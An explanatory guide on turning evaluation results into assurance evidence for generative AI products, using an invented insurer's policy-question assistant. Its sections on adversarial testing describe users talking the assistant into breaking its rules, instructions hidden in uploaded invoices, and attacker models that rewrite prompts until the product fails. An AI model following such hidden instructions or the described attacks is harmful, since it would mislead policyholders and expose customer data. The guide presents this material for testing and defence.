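# Using evaluation results as assurance evidence for generative AI products

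## What customers ask, and what counts as evidence

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. Most companies that use it buy it as part of a finished product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool that summarises medical notes. Before they sign, they ask the seller how the product fails and how often. Sellers often answer with evaluation results, which are records of tests in which someone put questions to the product and scored its replies. Assurance is the justified confidence a reader gains in a statement about the product by examining such evidence against stated criteria.

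The example used throughout is invented but ordinary. An insurer has an assistant on its website that answers policyholders' questions, such as "Does my policy pay for a hire car after an accident?", from the insurer's own documents. It receives about 40,000 questions a month, so a fault that spoils one answer in a thousand would mislead about forty people a month. The insurer is the client, which buys the assistant from a software company, the vendor, and relies on the evidence. The vendor is responsible for the assistant's behaviour and rents its language model from another company.

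Real insurers are close to this. *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026) reports on the American insurer's plans for such a customer-facing tool. *Introducing Axlerod* (Bradley, Hastings and Ahmed, 2026) describes a prototype developed with Safety Insurance, a regional carrier in New England. The prototype looks up policies for insurance agents and runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

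### Who asks, and what they have to decide

Several teams inside the insurer want evidence about the assistant, each to make a different decision. Procurement has to choose a vendor and settle the commitments in the contract. The security team decides whether the product may handle customer data. Lawyers decide which liabilities the insurer can accept if a policyholder acts on a wrong answer. The risk team decides whether the remaining failures are tolerable or some questions should go to a human instead. Outside the company, a regulator decides whether the insurer is treating its customers lawfully. A second insurer that covers businesses against losses from AI may also be involved, and its underwriters must decide whether to offer cover and at what price.

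This demand seems to be growing. techUK wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now require assurance evidence in due diligence, insurers weigh it in coverage decisions, and procurement teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. techUK is a trade association that works with DSIT, the British technology ministry, to build up the assurance market, so it has some interest in these claims being true.

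### The model and the product

The underlying model is the general-purpose language model that the vendor rents, and the product is the whole system that the policyholder uses. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the product's other usual parts. A filter screens the question before it reaches the model. Standing instructions, called a system prompt, set the tone and limits of the answer. A search component finds relevant passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Another filter checks the draft answer before the policyholder sees it.

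Model developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method, and vendors often quote them. A buyer can infer little about the product from such a score. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven language models on 5,592 harmful questions that a model ought to refuse. Each model answered first from its own knowledge, and then with five paragraphs that a search engine had retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% with the paragraphs. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with those sets the rate was still 7.9%. Sometimes the model drew harmful advice from a harmless passage, such as advice on evading pursuit from a text about police who track vehicles by GPS.

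Both runs used the same model. A vendor who quoted the 0.3% to a client would have described the model accurately but understated the document assistant's figure by a factor of about thirty.

The models in that experiment are old now, and its results do not make model scores worthless, because the ranking from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same when the models were given documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models with tighter control over which documents each one received, and the results were more mixed. All five gave more unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents were merely on the same topic, three of the five went back to roughly their usual rate or below it. But Qwen-2.5-7B, the third safest without documents, was the least safe once it had relevant documents to read, so its score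 without documents would have been a poor basis for choosing it.

There is a compact way to put the general point. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is everything the vendor wraps around it (instructions, document search, tools, interface) and C is the setting: who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. A model benchmark holds S and C at whatever its makers chose. The insurer's S and C are different, and further tests of M alone will not reveal how much that matters. Their illustration is a pair of imaginary medical assistants that share one model. One answers a question about drug interactions straight away, and the other first asks about the patient's medications and allergies. Tests of the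 model cannot tell the two apart.

Deployed services that use the same model can also score differently, though the size of the difference can be hard to determine. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring enterprise AI systems, covers eleven deployed systems and reports scores of 82.54 and 77.38 for two with the same declared model version on the same tasks. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 0.11 to 10.60 points, so the true difference could be close to zero.

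Some product failures have little to do with the model. Axlerod, the Safety Insurance prototype, gave the right billing plan 99.3% of the time but found the right policy number only 80.7% of the time. Bradley and colleagues attribute most of those errors to common names that many policyholders share. Gemini benchmarks would not measure these errors because they don't contain Safety Insurance's customer list.

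### Who can see what

The companies behind a product form a supply chain, and the knowledge needed to test the product well is spread across them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safeguards and specialist knowledge, and users shape it further as they talk to it. Each can generally see and control only the part it manages. For the insurance assistant, the division is roughly as follows.

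| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model, the model's internals, its own test results | What the insurer promises its customers, and what they do with the answers |
| Vendor | Its instructions, filters and document search | The model's training, and some of the changes the developer makes to the model |
| Client (the insurer) | Its own documents, its customers' complaints | The vendor's instructions and filters, and nearly everything about the model |
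| People affected (policyholders) | The answer on the screen | Everything behind it, including how often it is wrong |

One company may fill several rows. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, provides models to others and runs its own chatbot. When the companies are separate, gaps in what each one knows matter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the users of a system understand best what they will do with it, but may never hear of failures that someone further up the chain has already found. The insurer knows that it rewrote its flood cover in the spring, and the vendor may know that its document search handles tables badly. If the flood limits are in a table, neither company's knowledge alone gives it a reason to test for the resulting error.

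Policyholders are in the worst position, and vendors rarely write for them. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, argues that well-founded trust has to extend beyond buyers to governments and affected communities, which would require sharing information much more widely than today.

### Tests, failures and claims

An evaluation suite is a fixed, documented collection of tests that someone else could run again. IMDA compares a benchmark to a school exam. It has a question paper (often with an answer key), a grading scale, and a grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model. For the assistant, the suite would contain policyholders' questions, the answers that the insurer's documents support, the rule for marking a reply right or wrong, and the run settings.

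The suite should test for failure modes, the distinct ways the product can go wrong. IMDA groups the common ones under five risks: false or invented statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts written to override the safeguards. For an insurer's assistant, these risks need to be made more specific. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions about AI policy, describes searches that returned another country's rules and confident wrong answers based on outdated documents. An insurer's assistant could fail in the same way if it retrieved the policy wording for a neighbouring state or from last year.

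The closest study to the example is Beauchemin and Khoury's *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026), in which 154 students and staff of Laval University in Quebec questioned an assistant about car insurance contracts. Users reacted positively to about 82% of its 3,759 answers and negatively to fewer than 3%. Yet the more knowledgeable participants found that it had invented an exclusion in the standard policy, cited a rare contract form that did not apply, and given two contradictory answers to one question. These reports come from written comments, so they show that the faults exist but not how common they are.

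Whether the 82% was evidence of a good product depends on the claim being made. A claim is a statement about the product precise enough for evidence to support or refute it, and a test result counts as evidence only in relation to a claim. The Laval ratings are decent evidence that those users liked the assistant, but poor evidence that its answers were right, because a person who has to ask whether an exclusion exists is unlikely to notice an invented one. IMDA says that no pass mark can apply to all applications, since a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general enquiries.

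Clients and outside testers mostly have to rely on black-box testing, in which they send inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between. The advantage is that they test the product as a policyholder would use it, with all its parts working together. But black-box testing can also make the product look better than it is. The assistant might retrieve an irrelevant document and still give the right answer, by luck or from the model's general knowledge, and only a tester with access to the search results would catch the fault.

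### The parties to assurance

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". In this broad sense, a vendor can assure its own product. Accountants, who have long sold assurance on other subjects, use the term more strictly. Their scheme is worth borrowing because it makes clear who owes what to whom.

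*The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), sets out three separate parties to an assurance engagement. The responsible party answers for the information, the practitioner examines it and gives a conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. A vendor that commissions a review only for its own use has therefore not obtained assurance in this sense, even if the review is good.

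In the example, the vendor makes the claim, an outside firm (the practitioner) examines it and the insurer relies on the result. Either the vendor or the insurer may hire the practitioner, and according to ICAEW the practitioner has to demonstrate independence in both cases. A practitioner that helped design the vendor's controls, for example, would be reviewing its own work. The insurer in turn makes a claim when it tells its regulator that the assistant treats customers fairly, and it may have little to support that claim except what the vendor gave it.

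### Four kinds of document

Clients receive evidence as documents. Four kinds are common, and some support a claim much more strongly than others.

Marketing statements are the weakest evidence. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patient data for hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general's office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate". The company denied any wrongdoing and settled in September 2024. The terms included disclosure requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Even if the rates were accurate, a hospital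 could not check them without knowing what counted as severe, how many summaries were read, and who judged them.

A vendor's own test report can serve as evidence. If it describes the questions, the scoring rules and the version of the product, a competent reader can look for flaws in it and perhaps repeat part of the work. Transparency reports, in which a company describes its own system and test results, provide the same level of evidence. The weakness of both is that the vendor chose the tests, ran them, and decided which results to publish.

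For a third-party test report, an outside organisation runs the tests. Singapore has done the most visible work here. The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot required testers to be outside organisations and to test the application as well as the model. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark questions, except to check for offensive or dangerous content in public-facing products. Separately, the testing firm Resaro examined Singapore Airlines' search assistant, which also answers from documents, and published its method in *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. Using an outside tester removes one conflict of interest but not all of them, since the company under test may still pay the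 tester and set the scope. Quality may also vary, and the UK government concedes that the standard of the assurance services on sale is "currently unclear".

A formal opinion offers the strongest support. It comes from an attestation, an engagement in which an independent practitioner gives a written conclusion on another party's claim. ICAEW explains that the practitioner is responsible for deciding which procedures to carry out, when, and how extensively, until the evidence is sufficient. The practitioner must then reach a conclusion and take responsibility for it, whereas a testing firm can run the tests in its contract and hand over the scores.

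This order applies only to documents about the same claim. The insurer would learn more about wrong answers from a vendor report that included the questions, the scoring rules and every failure than from a formal opinion that the vendor followed its own testing procedure.

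## Turning a customer's question into a claim that can be tested

A client's first question about a generative AI product is often "Does it hallucinate?" No test can answer the question in that form. Every language model sometimes invents things, so the literal answer is yes even for a good product. An insurer, for example, wants to know whether its assistant will mislead policyholders often enough, and badly enough, to matter. Before anyone can test that, the vendor and the insurer have to agree on what counts as a failure, its severity, the unit they will count, the population of uses, the product version, the threshold and the confidence required.

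### Does it hallucinate?

People use "hallucination" for several faults. Suppose the assistant promises a policyholder a hire car for fourteen days. The policy contradicts that answer if it sets the limit at seven days, but merely fails to support it if it gives no limit. AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard score called "faithfulness" can measure either fault, depending on how the tester sets it up. The insurer should count both, because a policyholder may rely on a promise the insurer never made.

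An answer can also mislead by omission. "Yes, your policy pays for a hire car" is harmful if the cover applies only when an approved garage does the repair. IMDA therefore scores both precision, the share of the answer's statements that are accurate, and completeness, the share of the required information that the answer contains. The insurer needs a separate claim for each, since a vendor can raise precision by making the answers shorter.

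The next step is to grade errors by severity. The grades should depend on what could happen if the policyholder acts on the answer, because a small error in the text can do a lot of damage. For the assistant, the grades might look like this.

| Grade | Likely result if the policyholder acts on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Nothing of consequence | Gives a claim form the wrong name |
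| 2, moderate | Lost time or a small cost | Sends the policyholder to the wrong department |
| 3, serious | A loss of money that is hard to recover | Promises a hire car that the policy excludes |
| 4, critical | A large uninsured loss, or danger to someone | Tells a homeowner that a policy without flood cover pays for floods |

Under IMDA's guidance, severity also depends on whether the product affects vulnerable people, is open to the public, or connects to other systems. If the assistant could also file claims, some of its mistakes would move up a severity grade. People who know the work have to define the grades. One product in the Singapore pilot summarised medical reports. A standard quality score could give every fact in a report equal weight, so a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps could score well and still be useless to the doctor.

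The choice of unit can greatly change the reported error rate. For example, a test might cover 1,000 answers, each with five factual statements, in conversations of four answers. If 20 answers contain one false statement each, all in different conversations, the error rate is 0.4% of statements, 2% of answers or 8% of conversations. All three figures are correct, and a vendor who wants to look good will quote the lowest. Counting statements helps developers find faults, but a policyholder acts on a whole answer, so the answer is the better unit here.

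The population is the set of uses that the rate describes. Suppose three quarters of the assistant's 40,000 monthly questions are routine ones about payment dates and office hours, and it gets 0.2% of them wrong. The rest are about what the policy covers, and it gets 4% wrong. The overall error rate is 1.15%, but the insurer most needs to know the 4% rate. The claim should therefore be about questions on cover, limits, exclusions and deadlines. It should also specify the languages and whether it includes questions the assistant ought to decline, such as requests for legal advice.

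Then the parties have to identify the product. The claim should give the release number, the model version, the date of the policy documents and any settings that affect the output, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words.

The threshold is the highest failure rate that the client will accept. IMDA recommends setting it before the tests, so that nobody can change it to suit the results. It can be based on human performance. If recorded calls show that the insurer's own staff give seriously wrong answers to 1% of questions about cover, the assistant should do at least as well. With 10,000 such questions a month, a 1% threshold would still allow about 100 seriously wrong answers, and the insurer's risk team should know that number when it agrees to the threshold.

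For some failures, even a low rate is unacceptable. IMDA calls the thresholds for these "hard gates". The insurer could set one for critical errors, so that a single critical error in the test set would block the release until the vendor had fixed it. Passing a hard gate does not show that the failure never happens, and IMDA concedes that a product that passes every known case may still produce forbidden content in unusual ones. IMDA also allows a developer to change a threshold after testing if there is a good reason, so a client should ask for both the original and the revised figure.

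Finally, the claim needs a confidence level, because the error rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate. If 0.8% of the sampled answers are wrong, the true rate could still be above 1%. The result supports the claim at 95% confidence only if the upper end of the confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data, is below the threshold. Stricter thresholds require more test questions.

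Together these choices give a template:

> For [version and settings], when [population of uses], fewer than [threshold] of [unit] contain [failure] of [severity], at [confidence].

With the blanks filled in, the insurer's claim might read:

> This claim covers release 4.2 with the policy documents of 1 November 2026. When policyholders ask in English about cover, limits, exclusions or deadlines, fewer than 1% of answers contain a serious or critical error, at 95% confidence. An error is a statement that the documents contradict or do not support.

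The template also shows what a vendor's advertising leaves out. For example, Pieces Technologies advertised a "severe hallucination rate" to hospitals, but the rate has no unit as WilmerHale quotes it, so it could refer to summaries, sentences or words. Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises such a metric in the next five years, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces still maintains that its error rate is accurate, according to Healthcare Dive.

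### Can it leak our data?

This question has to be split in two before anyone can define the failure. The first part is what the assistant reveals in its answers, which a tester can probe. The second is what the vendor and its suppliers do with the insurer's data, which a tester can't learn by talking to the assistant.

The same answer can be good service or a breach, depending on who receives it. The assistant may tell a policyholder her own premium but not her neighbour's. The claim must therefore specify the data, the recipient and the level of access. IMDA counts internal guidelines, passwords and the product's own instructions as sensitive, as well as personal records. The severity of a breach depends on the kind of data and the number of people it concerns.

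The population must include people who are trying to get the data. IMDA recommends that most leak tests be targeted, meaning that the tester asks for a specific record the product can reach, such as a named customer's phone number. Testers can also plant invented "canary" records in the documents and check whether they appear in answers. The language of the test also matters, because some safeguards that worked in English failed in Chinese when the security firm Vulcan tested a manufacturer's internal chatbot in the Singapore pilot.

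A product that refuses nearly every request will have a low leak rate, so a second claim should limit how often the assistant refuses legitimate requests. The best protection may be outside the model. If the assistant's search component cannot open other customers' files, the model cannot reveal what is in them. The evidence for this is a description of the access controls and a test of whether they work, which a security team will find more persuasive than many examples of the model refusing.

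### Can a user talk it into breaking its rules?

An average success rate is the wrong measure here because it assumes prompts are drawn at random from the test set, while an attacker looks for a prompt that works and then reuses it. Suppose only one prompt in a test set of 1,000 gets the assistant to promise cover that the policy excludes, and it works every time. The average success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds that prompt will always succeed. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%.

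In one such case from the pilot, the testing firm AIDX turned 68 sensitive questions into 680 hostile prompts for the customer-service chatbots that Fourtitude builds for other businesses. AIDX combined the prompts with ten attack techniques and based the overall safety score on the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved their goal. This score is useful for comparing two releases of a chatbot, but it does not show whether an attacker who keeps using the most effective of the ten techniques will succeed.

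Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sets its default pass mark at 95% safe responses, partly on the grounds that most users are harmless. That reasoning suits cases where users provoke an unsafe response by accident or half-seriously. For the most serious outcomes, such as advice that could mislead citizens, Litmus treats even one failure as a reason to investigate.

A claim about determined attackers should describe the effort that failed. A supplier might tell an insurer, "Two experienced testers, each with 40 hours and an ordinary policyholder's access, could not make release 4.2 reveal another customer's personal data or promise excluded cover." Because the claim states the testers' goals and resources, the insurer can judge whether real attackers would have more time, skill or access. It does not show that nobody could succeed. If the assistant reads files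 that policyholders upload, the claim also has to cover indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions inside a document such as a repair invoice.

### Building the list of failures

Customers do not ask about every failure that matters, so the vendor needs a fuller list. AI Verify Foundation describes two ways to make one. A team can start from a comprehensive risk framework and rate each risk for its own use case, as the accountancy firm PwC did with Standard Chartered's email-drafting tool. Or it can start from what the company and the people affected care about, as the testers of Changi Airport's public chatbot did. The second approach is often quicker, but the team may have to justify its choices later. An insurer in a regulated market would probably want both.

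Whichever way it starts, the team should go through real uses with people who do the work. Claims handlers know which clauses customers misread and which mistakes are expensive. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, worked from its common uses to its risks and found that someone might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions, a risk that a generic list would probably miss.

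Past incidents reveal failures that nobody thought of in the meeting. The insurer can search its complaints and call transcripts, and the vendor can look for answers that human staff overruled. Studies of similar products help too. In the Laval University trial of a car insurance assistant, for instance, the assistant invented an exclusion, cited a rare contract form in the wrong place, and gave contradictory answers to one question, all of which belong on the insurer's list of failures.

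Published lists are most useful at the end, as a check for omissions. The insurer might apply the five risk areas of IMDA's Starter Kit (version 1.0, January 2026) as follows:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** does the assistant misstate the policy, or answer questions outside its subject?
- **Bias in decision making:** does its advice change when only the customer's name, age or sex changes?
- **Undesirable content:** can it produce offensive or illegal material, and how easily?
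- **Data leakage:** can it reveal customer records or its own instructions?
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** do hostile instructions work, whether a user types them or hides them in a document?

IMDA points to longer catalogues of attacks from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE and from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. New techniques appear often, so a tester should use the latest versions.

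### What companies chose to test in Singapore

The Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how companies make these choices. Its 17 deployers came from ten industries. Every product had to be in use or intended for use, and had to undergo technical tests rather than a paperwork review. Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, then picked some to test in the time available.

Inaccuracy, which included incomplete and inconsistent answers, came first by a clear margin. Breaches of the rules for the particular use and unsafe content came next, followed by reputational damage and unfair bias. Security and data disclosure were near the bottom. The order partly reflects who took part. Twelve of the 17 products were for employees, and twelve had a human in the process. Leaks may matter more to an insurer whose assistant talks directly to the public.

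The deployers also turned these risks into things they could count. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one measure was the share of refused requests that it should have answered. Tookitaki, whose assistant helps with money-laundering investigations, checked whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct in the assistant's reports.

Testers used standard benchmarks on only five of the products. These benchmarks suit risks that are much the same everywhere, such as toxic language. Testers could not use them to check answers drawn from a company's internal documents, because no public benchmark contains the right answers. More often, they simulated unusual situations (ten products) or wrote questions for the product's specific use (nine).

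Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, and 13 of the 17 reported it. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but experts had to annotate them again for automated tests. Some testers also struggled to get access to the product, confidential material or the experts' time, and three found it hard to get repeatable results. Deciding what to test took so long that most ran only a few hundred test cases.

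The pilot is better evidence about how to design tests than about how well products work. AI Verify Foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the test results, so their report cannot show how many of the 17 products met their targets.

### Questionnaires and procurement rules

Many clients send every vendor the same questionnaire. One of the main ones for AI is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The questionnaire asks whether a company has particular controls in place, with space to justify the answers and provide evidence. Its 320 questions are based on a catalogue of 247 controls in 18 areas (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). A vendor can publish its own answers in the Alliance's registry, which counts as Level 1, or go on to a third-party audit for Level 2.

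One sample question in the questionnaire is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A vendor could truthfully answer yes even if its assistant misstates one policy limit in ten. The questionnaire is a good way to learn how a company manages security and privacy, but it does not measure how often the product fails, so a client that wants a failure rate has to ask for it separately.

Governments have begun to set their own requirements for evidence. In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which sets out what federal agencies should request when they buy language models, so that they can check that the models are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask for the acceptable use policy, summary documents (model, system or data cards), user guides, and a way to report bad outputs.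 If an agency decides it needs more, it can ask for the results and methods of bias tests, the system prompts, and any filters or changes that a reseller has added.

The compulsory list in OMB's memo is weak evidence about a product, because the test scores in the cards it requires usually come from benchmarks of the model, not the product. A critique in Lawfare objects that the memo lets vendors choose much of what they provide and evaluate themselves. It also accuses the administration of exempting existing contracts. That is slightly overstated, because OMB tells agencies to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

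The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, has written a contract clause about data. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft barred language models from training on government data and set separate duties for the model's developer, its host, the firm that adapts it and the firm that sells the finished service. The draft did not require contractors to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA took in some public comments and then issued a version for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives the effective date as 19 October.

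### Which evidence answers which question

The table lists common questions and the evidence a client should request for each. Behavioural tests, in which someone uses the product and scores what it does, can answer only some of these questions.

| Customer's question | Can behavioural tests answer it? | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it give wrong answers? | Yes | Error rates by severity on representative questions, scored against the client's documents |
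| Does it refuse questions it should answer? | Yes | Refusal rate on legitimate questions |
| Does it treat groups of customers differently? | Partly | Results for paired questions that differ only in the customer's details, plus outcomes in real use |
| Can it reveal one customer's data to another? | Partly | Targeted leak tests, plus a description and test of the access controls |
| Can a user talk it into breaking its rules? | Partly | A record of the attackers' goals, methods, time and successes |
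| Will it behave the same way next month? | No, only at the time of the test | A contractual duty to announce changes, and repeat tests after each one |
| Where did the training data come from? | No | The model developer's data documentation, and a warranty in the contract |
| How long do you keep our data, and do you train on it? | No | Contract terms, retention settings, and an audit of storage and deletion records |
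| Which companies handle our data, and in which countries? | No | A list of suppliers and locations, backed by the contract |

Behavioural tests cannot answer questions about data retention, because a vendor that deletes conversations after thirty days and one that keeps them for ten years can sell assistants that behave identically. Tests can provide some evidence about training data. If a model recites a long passage from a private document that nobody has given it, the document was probably in its training data. If it does not recite the passage, the client has learned very little, since models do not reproduce most of what they were trained on. The vendor may not know the answer either, in which case it should pass the question to the developer instead of guessing.

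## Building and running the tests

The insurer and the vendor can now test the claim that fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers to policyholders' questions about cover contain a serious or critical error. The tester still has to choose the questions, mark the replies and decide how to handle problems during the run. Any of these choices can move the measured rate across the 1% threshold. Model developers face the same problem. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

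Official guidance on these choices is new. NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides automated benchmarking into three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It still seems to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public version until 31 March 2026, and in early December the news list on the NIST AI centre's site showed no final version.

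The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on that draft. The network consists of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and this is its first such guide, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide mostly covers tests of what a model can do and leaves out adversarial testing and the building of new tests. IMDA's Starter Kit covers both for finished products. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that NIST put out for comment in August, describes a four-stage method for customised assessments.

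### Where the questions come from

Real usage logs are the best guide to what policyholders ask and how they word it ("car in garage after crash do i get another one"). If the assistant is new, the insurer can use call transcripts and searches on its website instead. Logs contain personal data, which the insurer has to remove before a tester sees them. They don't include the correct answers, so a claims handler has to look up each one. They also contain few questions about anything that changed recently, such as the flood cover the insurer rewrote in the spring.

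Claims handlers and other experts can write questions to fill those gaps. But the error rate depends on how hard the questions are, so a set of only trick questions or only easy ones won't show how often the product fails in normal use.

A language model can write thousands of questions from the policy documents in an afternoon. IMDA suggests this for testers who have only a small set of good examples. But a question generated from a clause tends to repeat the clause's vocabulary. A search component can match "Does the policy provide a courtesy vehicle following an insured incident?" much more easily than the same question in a policyholder's own words. Someone also has to check the generated answers, since the model can get the policy wrong.

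Public benchmarks cost almost nothing and let a client compare products. However, a model may have seen the questions in training, and the International Network warns that it may then score higher than it would on unseen ones.

Most test sets will mix these sources. The tester should label every question with its source and compare the results, because a product that does much better on generated questions than on real ones will probably do worse in use than its overall test results suggest. The set also needs harmless questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone. Anthropic gives the example of a user asking for the right dose of a drug. Similarly, a policyholder might ask whether to drive a damaged car to the garage.

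### Everyday questions and rare ones

A random sample of real questions gives a direct estimate of how often policyholders get a wrong answer, but it contains few of the rare questions where a mistake is expensive. Suppose 2% of questions about cover concern floods. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20, so the tester instead draws 300 flood questions and 700 others. The assistant gets 24 of the flood questions (8%) and 7 of the others (1%) seriously wrong.

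Pooled, that is 31 errors in 1,000 answers, or 3.1%. Policyholders would not meet errors that often, because they seldom ask about floods. To estimate the rate in use, the tester weights each group by its share of real questions:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 8% = 1.14%

The insurer needs both the 1.14% and the 8%. A random sample would probably have turned up only one or two flood errors, too few for anyone to notice the pattern. The weighting works only if the insurer knows what share of its questions concern floods, so the test report has to give the shares and where they came from.

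As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sample sizes are enough to find common faults but far too small to support a 1% threshold. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but it actually takes about 92,000. With 10,000 random prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Random sampling is therefore impractical for finding the rarest failures, and testers have to target them directly.

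### Adversarial testing

In red teaming, testers probe the product freely and adapt each prompt to the last reply. The exercise can target a listed failure, such as revealing a customer's address, or be open-ended, to find failures missing from the list. IMDA recommends subject experts for targeted work and a mix of people for open-ended work. Testers don't always have to act as attackers. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries probe language models for cultural bias in their own languages. The experts found that bias was not uncommon, both in everyday use and under attack.

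Software can do part of this testing. An attacking language model writes a prompt, scores the reply and rewrites the prompt until the product breaks its rules. In the Singapore pilot, the firm Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's public chatbot this way in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and misinformation. IMDA suggests that future tests add more attacks specific to the setting. An insurer would need such attacks, since a general-purpose tool may not flag "confirm in writing that you will pay my claim" as a dangerous request.

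Red-team results should not count toward the overall failure rate, because testers pick prompts they expect to cause failures. The useful records are the successful attacks and the number of turns each one took. The vendor can add those attacks to the evaluation suite and test every later release against them.

### The whole product and its parts

The claim is about the product, so the test that supports it has to run the whole product, through the interface policyholders use and with every filter switched on. It should include conversations as well as single questions, because a follow-up such as "And if my daughter was driving?" makes sense only after the question before it. IMDA says fixed benchmarks handle such exchanges poorly, though Anthropic reports that tests with several turns have become increasingly common as AI has improved.

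Testing each part of the product separately shows why an answer was wrong. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the consultancy Thoughtworks, stresses that document search and answer writing fail in different ways. If the search component finds last year's policy, the model can write a clear answer that is faithful to that document but wrong. If the search finds the right policy, the model can still misread it or add something that isn't in it. The vendor would fix the first fault in the document index and the second in the model or its instructions.

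IMDA describes two ways to test one part of a product. The tester can isolate the part, for example by giving the model the correct clause and checking what it writes. Or the tester can switch the part off and see how the whole product's results change, which also reveals interactions between parts. For example, an output filter that blocks leaks might also block legitimate answers about a policyholder's own premium.

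A vendor that has tested only the parts of its product does not know how often the whole product is wrong. Suppose the search finds the right clause for 95% of questions, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has that clause. Multiplying the two gives about 90%, but the product's actual accuracy could be higher if the model sometimes answers correctly without the clause, or lower if a filter removes half of a good answer.

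### Scoring the answers

Exact rules suit facts with one right value, such as a policy number, a date or an amount. A short program can check them, costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result. Exact rules work poorly on free text. A rule that looks for "seven days" would reject "a week", and it would accept "You can keep the hire car for seven days, or longer if the garage is slow", even though the second half is an invented promise.

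Claims handlers would catch that promise and know how much it might cost, but they are slow. At three minutes an answer, two handlers who each mark 1,000 answers need 100 hours between them. They should work independently, without knowing which release they are marking, and a third can settle their disagreements. Their rate of disagreement is worth reporting, because if two experts disagree on 5% of the answers about whether there is a serious error, nobody can say with much confidence that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%.

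An automated judge is a language model that scores another system's outputs. It can apply written criteria to far more free text than a team of experts could. IMDA warns that judges can be inconsistent between runs and can share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. It wants them to supplement experts, especially when the stakes are high. A judge fine-tuned for one task, such as spotting unsupported statements, tends to be more consistent but less useful for other tasks.

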